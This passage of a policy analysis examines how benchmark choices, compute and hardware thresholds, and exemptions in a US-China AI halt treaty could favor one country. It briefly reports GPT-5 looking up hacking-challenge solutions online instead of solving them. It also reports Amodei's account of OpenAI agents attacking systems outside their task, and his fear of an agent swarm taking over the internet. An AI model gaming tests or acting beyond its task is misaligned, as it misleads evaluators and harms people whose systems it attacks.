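GPT-5.5 leads by 33 to 39 points on three benchmarks and by an average of four points on the other six. DeepSeek V4 beats Anthropic's Opus 4.6, an American model from February 2026, on FrontierScience and all the mathematics tests, but loses to it on the other five benchmarks.

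CAISI combines the scores using item response theory, a method from educational testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. The probability that model i solves task j is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. CAISI fits the abilities to all the results and puts them on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 gets 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 gets 800, so the American model's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high.

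The result depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI gives each of the five fields equal weight and splits that weight equally among the field's benchmarks. Cyber and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each, and software has two. DeepSeek V4 took nine tests, and the three with large gaps (cyber, abstract reasoning and one of the software tests) carry half of the total weight (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/10). In raw points, the average American lead is 20 with CAISI's weights, 14 if all nine tests count equally, and four if those three are excluded.

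Brand and Lambert (2026) make this criticism in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models, in a section that Brand mainly wrote. They note that CAISI ran only part of the cyber benchmark on DeepSeek V4 and extrapolated the rest, that PortBench is private, and that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboards. They see a gap of three to seven months between open and closed models on Epoch's index since early 2025. Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than the benchmarks suggest, while Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead. Lambert (2026) adds in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number for the gap hides which capabilities the models cover.

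CAISI addressed part of this problem by committing to its benchmarks before it saw the results, whereas DeepSeek selected the ones in its own report. CAISI also used private questions, which developers can't train on, while answers to public tests often leak into training data. DeepSeek V4 trails by seven points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 34 on PortBench, which is private. The larger gap may mean that PortBench is more accurate, or it may mean that PortBench is harder. An outsider can't tell which from the scores. Under a halt treaty, Beijing would have to accept a secret test written by the American government.

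The American evaluator also isn't neutral. CAISSI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, describes its job as evaluating "U.S. and adversary" systems and working to ensure American dominance of international standards. When NIST published the first evaluation in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates". The software developer Hartford called the evaluation a political hit piece in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He objected that there is no evidence of backdoors or spyware, but this does not address the published performance findings, in which the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

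Today American officials gain from tests that show a large American lead, and Chinese newspapers gain from reports of near parity. A halt treaty would reverse these incentives. If the threshold lay just ahead, an American delegation would have a reason to cite DeepSeek's own figures, and a Chinese delegation would have a reason to cite CAISI's.

The choice of questions within one subject can also reverse the order. In its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, CAISI used questions from two high-school mathematics competitions. On the Stanford set, Kimi scored 93.1 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91.8 percent. On the other set, GPT-5 scored 91.9 percent and Kimi scored 84.3 percent. The Stanford set has 58 problems, so Kimi's lead on it amounts to less than one question.

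### Elicitation, language and cut-offs

Elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance, can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. In its mathematics tests, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with a prompt from Z.ai that specifies how to format the explanation, answer and confidence. Without the prompt, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. The best American model led GLM-5.2 by about two points at most on the same tests, so the prompt made a larger difference than the gap between the American and Chinese models.

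Brand and Lambert think that CAISI's and Epoch's tests understate what every developer's models can do. Both use simple, standardized setups with a fixed limit on tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), while developers train their models to work inside richer tools such as Claude Code. Brand and Lambert note that results from such setups suggest models can't yet port an application to another language, although AI had just helped move Bun, a widely used JavaScript tool, from one language to another with a million lines of changes. If treaty inspectors used each developer's preferred tools, scores would rise and the halt would come sooner, but nobody knows how large the effect would be for each country. For PortBench, CAISI limited the models to one million weighted tokens. A limit in dollars would allow more work from the cheaper models, which are often Chinese.

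Internet access can also change a score. CAISI found that on a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 found a solution online three times instead of solving the problem, and OpenAI's o3 did so once. None of the other models tested did, including those from DeepSeek and Alibaba. A treaty test that allowed internet access would therefore have given these American models higher scores than one that did not.

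Test results also depend on which safeguards are left on. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the leading American models without their system-level safeguards, which sit outside the model and block dangerous requests. The public versions would refuse more tasks and cross a threshold later. CAISI left every model's built-in refusals in place. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 can remove those refusals, so the tests probably understate what it can do in an attacker's hands. Inspectors would have to decide whether to test a model as the company sells it or as a determined user could change it.

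The language of a test can also shift the result. When CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions, its answers matched about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. This test measured censorship, not dangerous ability, but negotiators setting a threshold for deception or political manipulation would also have to choose a test language. If Yu is right about the Chinese-language advantage, Beijing would have reason to prefer that inspectors test such abilities in English.

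Negotiators would also have to decide how often a model must succeed to cross the threshold. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. If one success is enough, both sides have already crossed the threshold. If the treaty requires success in half of the attempts, work on Kimi K3 could continue.

A threshold based on comparison with people can also favor one country. In the translated report on Huxiu, DeepSeek's R1, a model from January 2025, scored 38.6 percent on a virology test on which the human average was 22.6 percent. R1 would have crossed a threshold set at the human average but not one set at twice that average. The choice of people matters as much as the multiple, since amateurs, graduate students and practicing virologists would all have different averages.

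Finally, the cut-off can be absolute or relative. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 would have crossed an absolute cut-off of 1,000 and DeepSeek V4 would not. Opus 4.6 scored 999, plus or minus 27, so measurement error could have put it on either side. A relative cut-off would stop a program that improved too quickly, as Wagman's warning indicators of "rapid" growth and "sharp" movement might. The gap Bloomberg Intelligence reported between American and Chinese models shrank from 15 to 3 percent during 2026. If that percentage is the Chinese shortfall from the top American score, Chinese scores grew about 14 percent more than American ones (0.97 / 0.85 ≈ 1.14), and Chinese programs could have reached a limit on growth first. CAISI's data on DeepSeek V4, by contrast, showed the gap widening.

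Chinese institutes also publish risk evaluations, and theirs are closer in form to a halt threshold. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and Western models against "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk. None of the models crossed a red line, and none crossed a yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory couldn't rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line. The tests predate every 2026 model, but their seven risk areas include self-replication and deception, which CAISI's published capability comparisons leave out. The United States and China would have to agree on which areas to test before they could build a joint test suite.

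### Exemptions

An exemption changes the crossing order as effectively as a new metric, because it removes some models from the count.

An exemption for internal use before release would favor the country whose companies hold their best models back for longest. It would also severely weaken any trigger on automated AI research, which takes place inside companies. Even an exemption for previews could matter. In CAISI's July table, the best American score on ExploitBench is 57 percent with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 41 percent without it, against 21 percent for GLM-5.2, so excluding that model would nearly halve the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposes a partial remedy in which outside evaluators work within the company and have access like that of employees. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators. Chinese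 laboratories and the Chinese government would have to accept them too.

A military exemption would require negotiators to agree on which programs are military. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations and works on commercial systems, so its scores wouldn't show what a classified program could do. The House committee's report devotes an annex to Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the Chinese army's cyberspace force. American negotiators who consider such a company part of the military effort would not want the exemption to cover it, and Chinese negotiators could raise the same objection about American laboratories with defense contracts. The exemption would most benefit whichever state could move its researchers and chips into programs labeled military fastest.

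Scientific models would be hard to exempt because the leading general models are also the scientific ones. GPT-5.5 uses the same parameters to answer graduate-level science questions and to write exploits. An exemption for models "for scientific use" would depend on their purpose, and a state could declare almost any model scientific. A narrower exemption for models trained only on biological data would be easier to apply, but it could let through a system that designs pathogens. An exemption for industrial models would probably suit China. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers compete on different kinds of progress than their American rivals, partly because of Beijing's policy focus.

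### Does the trigger simply track the danger?

The order in which countries would cross a halt threshold is, by itself, poor evidence that anybody rigged the definition. A threshold should stop the most dangerous program, which will often be the most capable one. If an American negotiator complained that every serious trigger stops the United States first, the obvious reply would be that the United States is closest to the danger.

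American models lead by wide margins on three cyberattack tests with different formats. CAISI built one, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built another, and the third uses a simulated network. Someone who wanted a cyberattack threshold to halt China first would therefore need an unusual test.

Some people in the leading country also propose limits that would bind their own companies first. Amodei wants American law to set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. His own company would be among the first affected, which makes it hard to read the proposal as a trick against China. But he also wants Washington to keep its export controls while it pursues coordination with Beijing, and he considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. A speed limit puts a leader at less of a disadvantage when its rival is short of chips.

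In Finke's account of how limits get relaxed, accuracy generally trades off against verifiability, and the same should be true of the conditions that start a halt. Secret questions and months of elicitation would measure danger better than a public benchmark, but the state that had to stop would find the result harder to check.

The reply is weakest where the danger depends on who can use a model. If negotiators fear that humans will lose control of a very capable system, the obvious program to stop is the most advanced one, which is probably American. If they fear misuse, a slightly weaker model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards may be more dangerous than a stronger one behind a company's filters. The open model is probably Chinese, and Epoch estimates that it arrives about four months later. A state could therefore base the threshold on whichever danger would stop its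 rival first and defend the choice with accurate measurements.

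## How can definitions based on computing power or hardware favor one country?

Most treaty drafts avoid disputes over tests by limiting training compute, which developers can estimate before a dangerous model exists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* notes that developers are therefore less likely to cross a compute limit by accident than a capability threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that a compute limit is objective and that laws such as the EU's AI Act, with its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, already use one.

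These are reasons to think that a compute limit is easy to enforce. They don't show that it treats two national programs alike.

### The numbers in the MIRI draft

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the compute limits in rival treaty proposals range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, with separate limits on cluster speed. Scher and colleagues, at the bottom of that range, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require advance approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and cap further training of older models at 10^23. They would also require any group of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s to be in a facility that inspectors can visit.

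The hardware limit helps enforce the compute limits. Sixteen H100s, running at half their nominal speed in 8-bit arithmetic, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A small cluster outside the monitored sites could therefore complete a modest run without approval, but would be unlikely to complete a banned one.

The drafters put the ban at 10^24 because they expect models of that size to be safe with present algorithms and want a margin for progress before a treaty takes effect, perhaps one or two years after they wrote. They chose 10^22 so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by mistake. The cap of 10^23 is for old models whose weights are already public, since a treaty could stop large modifications to them even though nobody can stop people from running them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues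 think inspectors could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute admits that a limit of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably.

None of these reasons concerns which country would cross the limit first, but the number chosen affects that. The draft puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at roughly 5 × 10^24. Both are over the limit, so neither country could train such a model again from scratch. If negotiators raised the limit to 4.5 × 10^24, China could repeat R1 but the United States couldn't repeat gpt-oss-120B. Both figures are estimates, and a 15 percent error in each could reverse their order.

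### Two programs under one compute limit

Suppose two programs want to build equally capable models. The first needs 10^26 FLOP. The second has better algorithms and data and needs a quarter as much, 2.5 × 10^25. (These numbers are invented, like those for programs A and B earlier.) A treaty bans training runs above 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The first program can't build its model, but the second can build its own with half of its allowance to spare. If the second used its whole allowance, it would get a model that would take the first program 2 × 10^26 FLOP to build, four times the limit. Any limit between 2.5 × 10^25 and 10^26 stops only the first program. A lower limit stops both, and a higher one stops neither.

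Algorithms also improve, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If both programs improved at that rate, the first would fit under the limit after about seven and a half months. If the limit were 10^24, the second program would need 2.9 years to fit under it and the first 4.2 years. The second program's fourfold advantage in efficiency accounts for this gap of log 4 / log 3 years, or about 15 months. The gap is the same for any fixed limit low enough to stop both programs at the start, so tightening the limit further doesn't reduce it.

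A treaty that also restricted research on better algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose, could make the advantage permanent, because the first program could not legally catch up by inventing its own methods.

But their draft also has rules that could hurt the efficient program. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, the developer must submit all its training code, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run. If the efficient program's advantage came from secret methods, it would have to disclose them to its rival's inspectors or do without them.

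It is uncertain which country would be the efficient one. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of American policy, notes that DeepSeek built advanced models despite American controls on chip exports. A developer that can't buy enough chips has a strong reason to save compute. The essay also quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had "arbitrarily large amounts of compute". If a shortage of chips is holding Chinese developers back, a common limit would suit Beijing, because American companies could no longer use their larger supply to train larger models. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their agreement.

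### What counts as training compute

The example so far counts only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Developers then use more compute for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on practice tasks. They may also train on synthetic data written by other models, or distill a larger "teacher" model into a smaller "student". Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether to count only pre-training or also post-training and the compute used to run the model.

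Suppose that the second program is efficient partly because it relies on these later stages. It spends 15 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning and another 15 × 10^24 on generating synthetic data with a teacher that took 200 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The first program spends 10 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning and uses no teacher. In units of 10^24 FLOP, the totals are:

| What the treaty counts | First program | Second program | Stopped by a limit of 50 | Stopped by a limit of 150 |
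|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 100 | 25 | first | neither |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 110 | 40 | first | neither |
| Plus synthetic data | 110 | 55 | both | neither |
| Plus the teacher's training | 110 | 255 | both | second |

The choice of limit and of what counts toward it can change which programs must stop, even if their models stay the same. If the limit is 50, counting the compute used to generate synthetic data is enough to stop the second program as well as the first. If the limit is 150, counting the teacher model's compute stops the second program but not the first.

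Published proposals differ on which computation to count. The EU's count includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). The MIRI draft's definition of a training run covers reinforcement learning but, read literally, not generating synthetic data, though inspectors would see the data for any run above 10^22 FLOP. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would count all the computation used to train a teacher model.

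Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar techniques let a developer match a teacher model with up to ten times less compute. They suggest that the law could either cover every student model whose teacher was above the threshold, regardless of the student's own compute, or apply a threshold ten times lower to students. In the example, with a limit of 50, either remedy would stop the second program, because its teacher is over 50 and its own 25 is over the lower limit of 5.

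Remedies for distillation, such as counting the teacher model's training compute toward the student's total, were proposed for domestic regulation. In a halt treaty, they would fall mainly on China if the House Homeland Security Committee is right that much of China's progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Counting the teacher's compute is still reasonable if the aim is to measure how much computing went into a model's abilities. But American companies rarely publish their training compute, so the figure used to stop a Chinese program might have to come from its American competitor. Model outputs are also scattered across the web, so a strict rule would classify almost every new model as a student of another. Negotiators would have to set a minimum share of teacher-written training data, and they could dispute that number too.

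The MIRI draft lets old models stay in use, so a state that owned a very large one when the treaty began could use it as a teacher to train small models within the limits. A state without one would have to rely on whatever models others had released. Leaving the teacher out of the count can therefore help the leading state as well as the follower.

Definitions can also limit further training either to a fixed amount of compute or to a percentage of what was already used on the model. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of that earlier compute. They base the figure on published scaling data in which 14.4 percent more compute reduced a model's prediction error by 2 percent, just enough to distinguish from noise. Under their rule, the owner of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could use up to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning before any of it counted,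 more than three times the estimated total for DeepSeek-R1. The owner of a model the size of R1 could use only 6 × 10^23. MIRI's flat cap of 10^23 would allow both owners the same amount, which is 0.1 percent of the larger model's compute and 2.5 percent of the smaller one's. A state with the largest models should therefore prefer a percentage, and a state with smaller ones a flat cap.

### Compute spent after training

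A developer can also get better answers by using more compute each time the model runs, for example by letting it reason for longer or by generating many attempts and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much of this inference compute reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. For mathematics and coding, they think 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute could reduce it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

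*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's threshold, the revoked American reporting rule and the emerging British regime and finds that none of them counts inference. It describes a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass but perhaps 10^24 if the model uses more inference. The first program in the example could use this method to get under the limit of 5 × 10^25 without training more efficiently. It would mainly need plenty of chips to run the model, so a treaty that ignored inference would help the state with more chips.

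Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting the extra inference into training compute. By their estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 FLOP per request. If its developer spent 10^14 instead, they would treat it as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. They doubt that many developers would try to evade a threshold this way, since every request would cost more. That objection is sound for a chatbot with millions of users, but weaker for a government that wants a model to find a few valuable software flaws or to work on AI research inside one laboratory.

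The conversion would also be hard to apply in a treaty. The developer can change the amount of inference at any time, so the same model could be legal one day and illegal the next. Aguirre instead proposes limiting the cluster that runs the model to 10^20 operations a second, the nominal speed of about 100,000 H100s, alongside a training limit of 10^27 FLOP. The speed limit would first constrain the state that builds the largest data centers, while a state with several smaller ones could run a copy of the model in each. Scher and colleagues leave inference on old models mostly unrestricted because controls on it would be more invasive, and argue for a halt before any model is dangerous simply to run.

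### Bits, chips and clusters

The definition of a single operation isn't neutral either. Chips can do arithmetic on numbers stored in 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits, and using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less exact. Scher and colleagues would count either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as one operation, and a 32-bit operation counts as two. This is presumably meant to keep developers from lowering their total by switching to numbers with fewer bits.

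If a treaty weighted operations by their bits instead, an 8-bit operation would count as half. Under the MIRI rule, a limit of 2 × 10^25 operations would stop a program that used 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 8 bits. The weighted rule would count only 1.25 × 10^25 and allow the program to continue. The country that had moved further toward low-precision training would want the weighted count, and could argue truthfully that its chips had done less work.

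The MIRI draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents, each defined as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second or, in bit-weighted terms, a total processing performance of 15,824. The conversion also has to work for Chinese chips, and the draft names Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 as an example of a cluster that would have to be monitored. The definition of a monitored cluster also has a memory limit, which a group of chips exceeds if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, even if it is slow.

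A hypothetical chip might have 80 percent of the H100's speed and 128 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. Ten of these chips would reach the 1,280-gigabyte memory limit, so an owner could keep only ten outside monitored sites. Those ten would have half the combined speed of the 16 H100s that another owner could keep. The memory rule is meant to make it harder to split an illegal training run across several small clusters, but it would be stricter for a country whose chips had more memory relative to their speed.

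A conversion based on nominal speed can also overstate a chip's performance. If a Chinese chip had the same nominal speed as an H100 but reached 30 percent of it in real training runs while the H100 reached 50 percent, sixteen of the Chinese chips would do the work of fewer than ten H100s. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that memory speed and the links between chips affect a cluster's practical performance, but they think such measures are too complex and variable to trigger a pause. Beijing could ask for its chips to be counted at less than their nominal speed, and Washington could answer that Chinese software would improve and make that adjustment too generous.

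Negotiators could also limit each chip instead of each cluster. A limit on the speed of a single chip would first affect the country that designs the fastest ones, and the other country could get around it by connecting more of its slower chips. A limit on clusters counts four slow chips the same as one chip four times as fast, but it requires a definition of "connected". In the MIRI draft, chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on one job. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building are enough to count as a cluster under that draft.

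### What export controls show

Governments have negotiated over hardware metrics before, in export controls. From 1991, the United States rated computers by a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that by the 2000s the formula greatly overstated the performance of machines built from ordinary processors. Calculating a rating sometimes required manufacturers' secrets, and even then experts disagreed about the result. In 2005 the United States and Japan proposed a replacement, and the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, accepted it unanimously. The Bureau's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put it into American law in April 2006.

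The new metric, Adjusted Peak Performance, is

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ,

where Rᵢ is the peak rate at which processor i does 64-bit arithmetic. The weight Wᵢ is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The stated reason for the 0.9 is the share of peak speed that vector machines had reached on "applications of interest". So two computers with the same peak speed could have ratings that differed by a factor of three, and the justification was empirical. A state that wanted a discount for its AI chips could cite this formula as a model.

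The rule on clusters had a larger effect. Exporters added up all the processors in a machine with a proprietary high-speed network, but if machines were connected by common networks such as Ethernet or InfiniBand, they counted only the fastest machine. The guide gives a Cray XT3 supercomputer with 4,096 processors a rating of 6.39. If a buyer connected 4,096 processors of the same speed by Ethernet, in servers of four, the rating would be 0.00624, about a thousand times lower, and adding more of these servers would not raise it. The formula also gave a rating of zero to any processor that couldn't do 64-bit arithmetic, which would have included a chip built only for low-precision AI training.

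A committee of industry and government representatives developed the formula, which largely freed from controls the standard servers that computer makers sold in large numbers. The Bureau says it wanted to concentrate controls on the specialized machines most useful for national security. Commercial and security motives are both plausible, and the published record doesn't show how much each mattered. It also doesn't show that the formula favored one member state over another.

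Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* reports that the Wassenaar members agreed in December 2009 to raise the performance cut-off for export controls. American law required the president to justify the new cut-off to Congress, which he did in February 2011. A halt treaty could likewise require any state that proposed a new cut-off to justify it.

The more recent American rules on AI chips were openly aimed at China. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. In October 2023, the department dropped the condition on links, which brought the A800 and H800 under control, and added a measure of performance per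 unit of chip area. The Cairo Review reports that Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the revised limits, and that Washington blocked it in April 2025, by which time American officials saw inference as the last chokepoint in hardware.

Each time, a company built a product just inside the definition, and the U.S. government then changed the definition. It could do so because it was writing the rules alone. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each veto a permanent change, so a gap that helped one of them might stay open.

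The American AI diffusion rule of January 2025 applied a compute threshold to models. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* describes the threshold as adjustable. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, the rule would have controlled exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, but not of weights that anyone could download. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the controls in general terms, as necessary for national security and foreign policy. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before the model controls had any practical effect.

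Exempting open-weight models was reasonable in an export control, since a government can't usefully restrict the export of a file that is already public. In a halt treaty, the same exemption would let a developer avoid the threshold by publishing its weights, which Chinese companies already do more often than American ones. The export rule is no longer in force, but Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* in August that the White House's framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models also left out open-weight models, although officials were considering a change. If American negotiators demanded that a halt cover open models, Chinese negotiators could point out that the United States had twice exempted them.

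## Have governments already shaped AI definitions to suit their own developers?

The United States wrote its export rules alone. The closest precedent for a threshold negotiated between governments with their own developers to protect is the one in the European Union's AI Act. Newer evidence comes from the autumn 2026 dispute over slowing AI down, in which company heads, ministries and advisers each proposed different wording.

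Both records mix facts with accusations. Here, a claim is "documented" if the actor's own text or public words establish it, "reported" if journalists describe documents or remarks they had access to, and "alleged" if someone infers a motive from who stood to gain.

### The European threshold

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI by its use. For example, software that screens job applicants would count as high-risk whatever model it ran on. In June 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, the European Parliament voted to add duties for the developers of the underlying models. By autumn, negotiators were discussing a tiered scheme with the heaviest duties for the most powerful models.

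In November, France, Germany and Italy objected. Reuters reported that in a joint paper, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. Developers would publish model cards, short descriptions of what a model can do and where it fails. The governments argued that the risk lay in applications of AI, not the technology itself. Public statements by German and French leaders document the industrial motive. Volker Wissing, then Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications rather than technology if it wanted to be among the leaders in AI. Emmanuel Macron complained in a speech that December that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced.

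The two start-ups with the most to lose were Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Mistral, founded in Paris in April 2023, had released one model. Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, announced a funding round of about $500 million in November 2023, backed by Bosch and SAP. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the Act should remain a law on product safety. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised Mistral, owned shares in it and campaigned against strict rules for models. These facts are documented. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks lobbying, also alleged that the start-ups had helped the large American companies weaken the Act. It cited Microsoft's investment in Mistral, announced in February 2024, after the negotiators had settled the text. The investment shows a shared interest but not who persuaded whom.

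The innocent explanation has some support. The three governments were defending the Commission's original design, nobody had tried rules for general-purpose models before, and Italy signed although it had no developer as prominent as Mistral. But both explanations could be true, and Wissing gave them in a single remark.

The three governments didn't get their way. Under the final Act, agreed in December 2023, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission may designate models below the threshold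 as carrying systemic risk. Crossing the threshold doesn't require a developer to halt training or release, although the Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market.

The Act doesn't explain how negotiators arrived at 10^25. The Commission later said that the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Both are American, and no European model was covered. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25, or about twice the threshold.

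A rough calculation shows how far away Mistral was. Training compute is approximately 6 × N × D, where N is the number of a model's parameters and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Mistral's only public model in November 2023 had about seven billion parameters. To reach 10^25 FLOP, it would have needed

D = 10^25 / (6 × 7 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^14,

or about 240 trillion tokens. Meta used about 15 trillion for its Llama 3 models the following spring. Even with a limit of 10^24, the Mistral model would have needed 24 trillion. The choice between the two numbers therefore made no difference to any model Mistral had on the market. It did matter for the next one. Mistral Large came out in February 2024, and Epoch's very uncertain estimate puts it at roughly 10^25, right on the line.

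The EU's threshold of 10^25 could be seen as favoring Mistral, Europe's best AI company, by leaving it room for one more generation of models. It could also follow from a definition based on "the most advanced models", which had to be drawn around OpenAI and Google because they were the most advanced developers. The American executive order of October 2023 had set its own reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, so European negotiators who cared only about sparing Mistral could have cited it to justify a higher figure. No public record shows a delegation bargaining over the number to protect a company, so that claim remains an allegation. The attempt to remove duties for models altogether is much stronger evidence of self-interest than the choice of threshold.

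The threshold also stopped favoring Europe fairly soon. By 2025, the models above it included Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 by Meta's account, and Mistral Large 2, by Epoch's estimate. The leading American models of late 2026 are almost certainly all above it. DeepSeek-R1 is below it, so the presumption covers a French model that was never at the frontier but not a Chinese one that came close. In July 2025, Mensch joined other European executives in asking Brussels to postpone parts of the Act for two years. A government that wants a compute threshold to protect its own developer would have to keep raising it. The Act lets the Commission do so on its own unless Parliament or the member states object.

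Also in July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on what counts toward training compute. Developers must include synthetic data and fine-tuning, and must estimate the total before the main run begins. The guidelines allow a 30 percent error, so a reported 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP could correspond to a true figure of up to 1.04 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold. A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes responsible for it when the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also above the threshold. The 15 percent rule that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed would have set the cutoff at 5.7 × 10^24.

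The one-third rule suits Europe, where many more companies adapt foreign models than train large ones. It also has an ordinary justification, since a small firm that fine-tunes Llama can't document training that Meta did, and few modifications of that size change how dangerous a model is. The Commission also raised the threshold for counting as a general-purpose model from 10^22 FLOP in its April draft to 10^23, which helped small developers everywhere, including American and Chinese ones. Both changes are consistent with favoritism, but neither is evidence of it.

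Halt negotiators might copy the EU AI Act's exemptions more readily than its numerical thresholds. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. It also exempts developers who publish their weights under a free license from some paperwork, unless their model carries systemic risk. Because Mistral published the weights of its early models, it stood to gain from this second exemption in 2023, as did Meta.

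### The slowdown essay and Beijing's answer

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and he followed it with proposals in November. Amodei says in the essay that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer because it now helps to build its successors. He also describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He fears that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

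His remedy has three steps. AI companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He writes that pacing does not mean halting training, and that it would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

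*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same essay asks Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centers. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei's prediction that such measures, done well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Anthropic argues in a policy paper that tighter controls on computing power could secure democracies a commanding lead by 2028. These proponents' own words therefore show that they pair a slowdown with measures to hold China back.

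The proposal's chip controls widen the gap between programs, while its pacing agreement alone does not. Take programs A and B from the invented example, with A seven points ahead in software and both gaining a point a month. If a pacing agreement halves both speeds, the gap stays at seven points. If chip controls then cut B's speed from 0.5 to 0.3 points a month, the gap grows by 0.2 points a month and reaches about 14 points after three years. A critic who wants to show that the plan favors the United States therefore has a stronger case against the controls than against pacing, although pacing makes the existing gap last longer.

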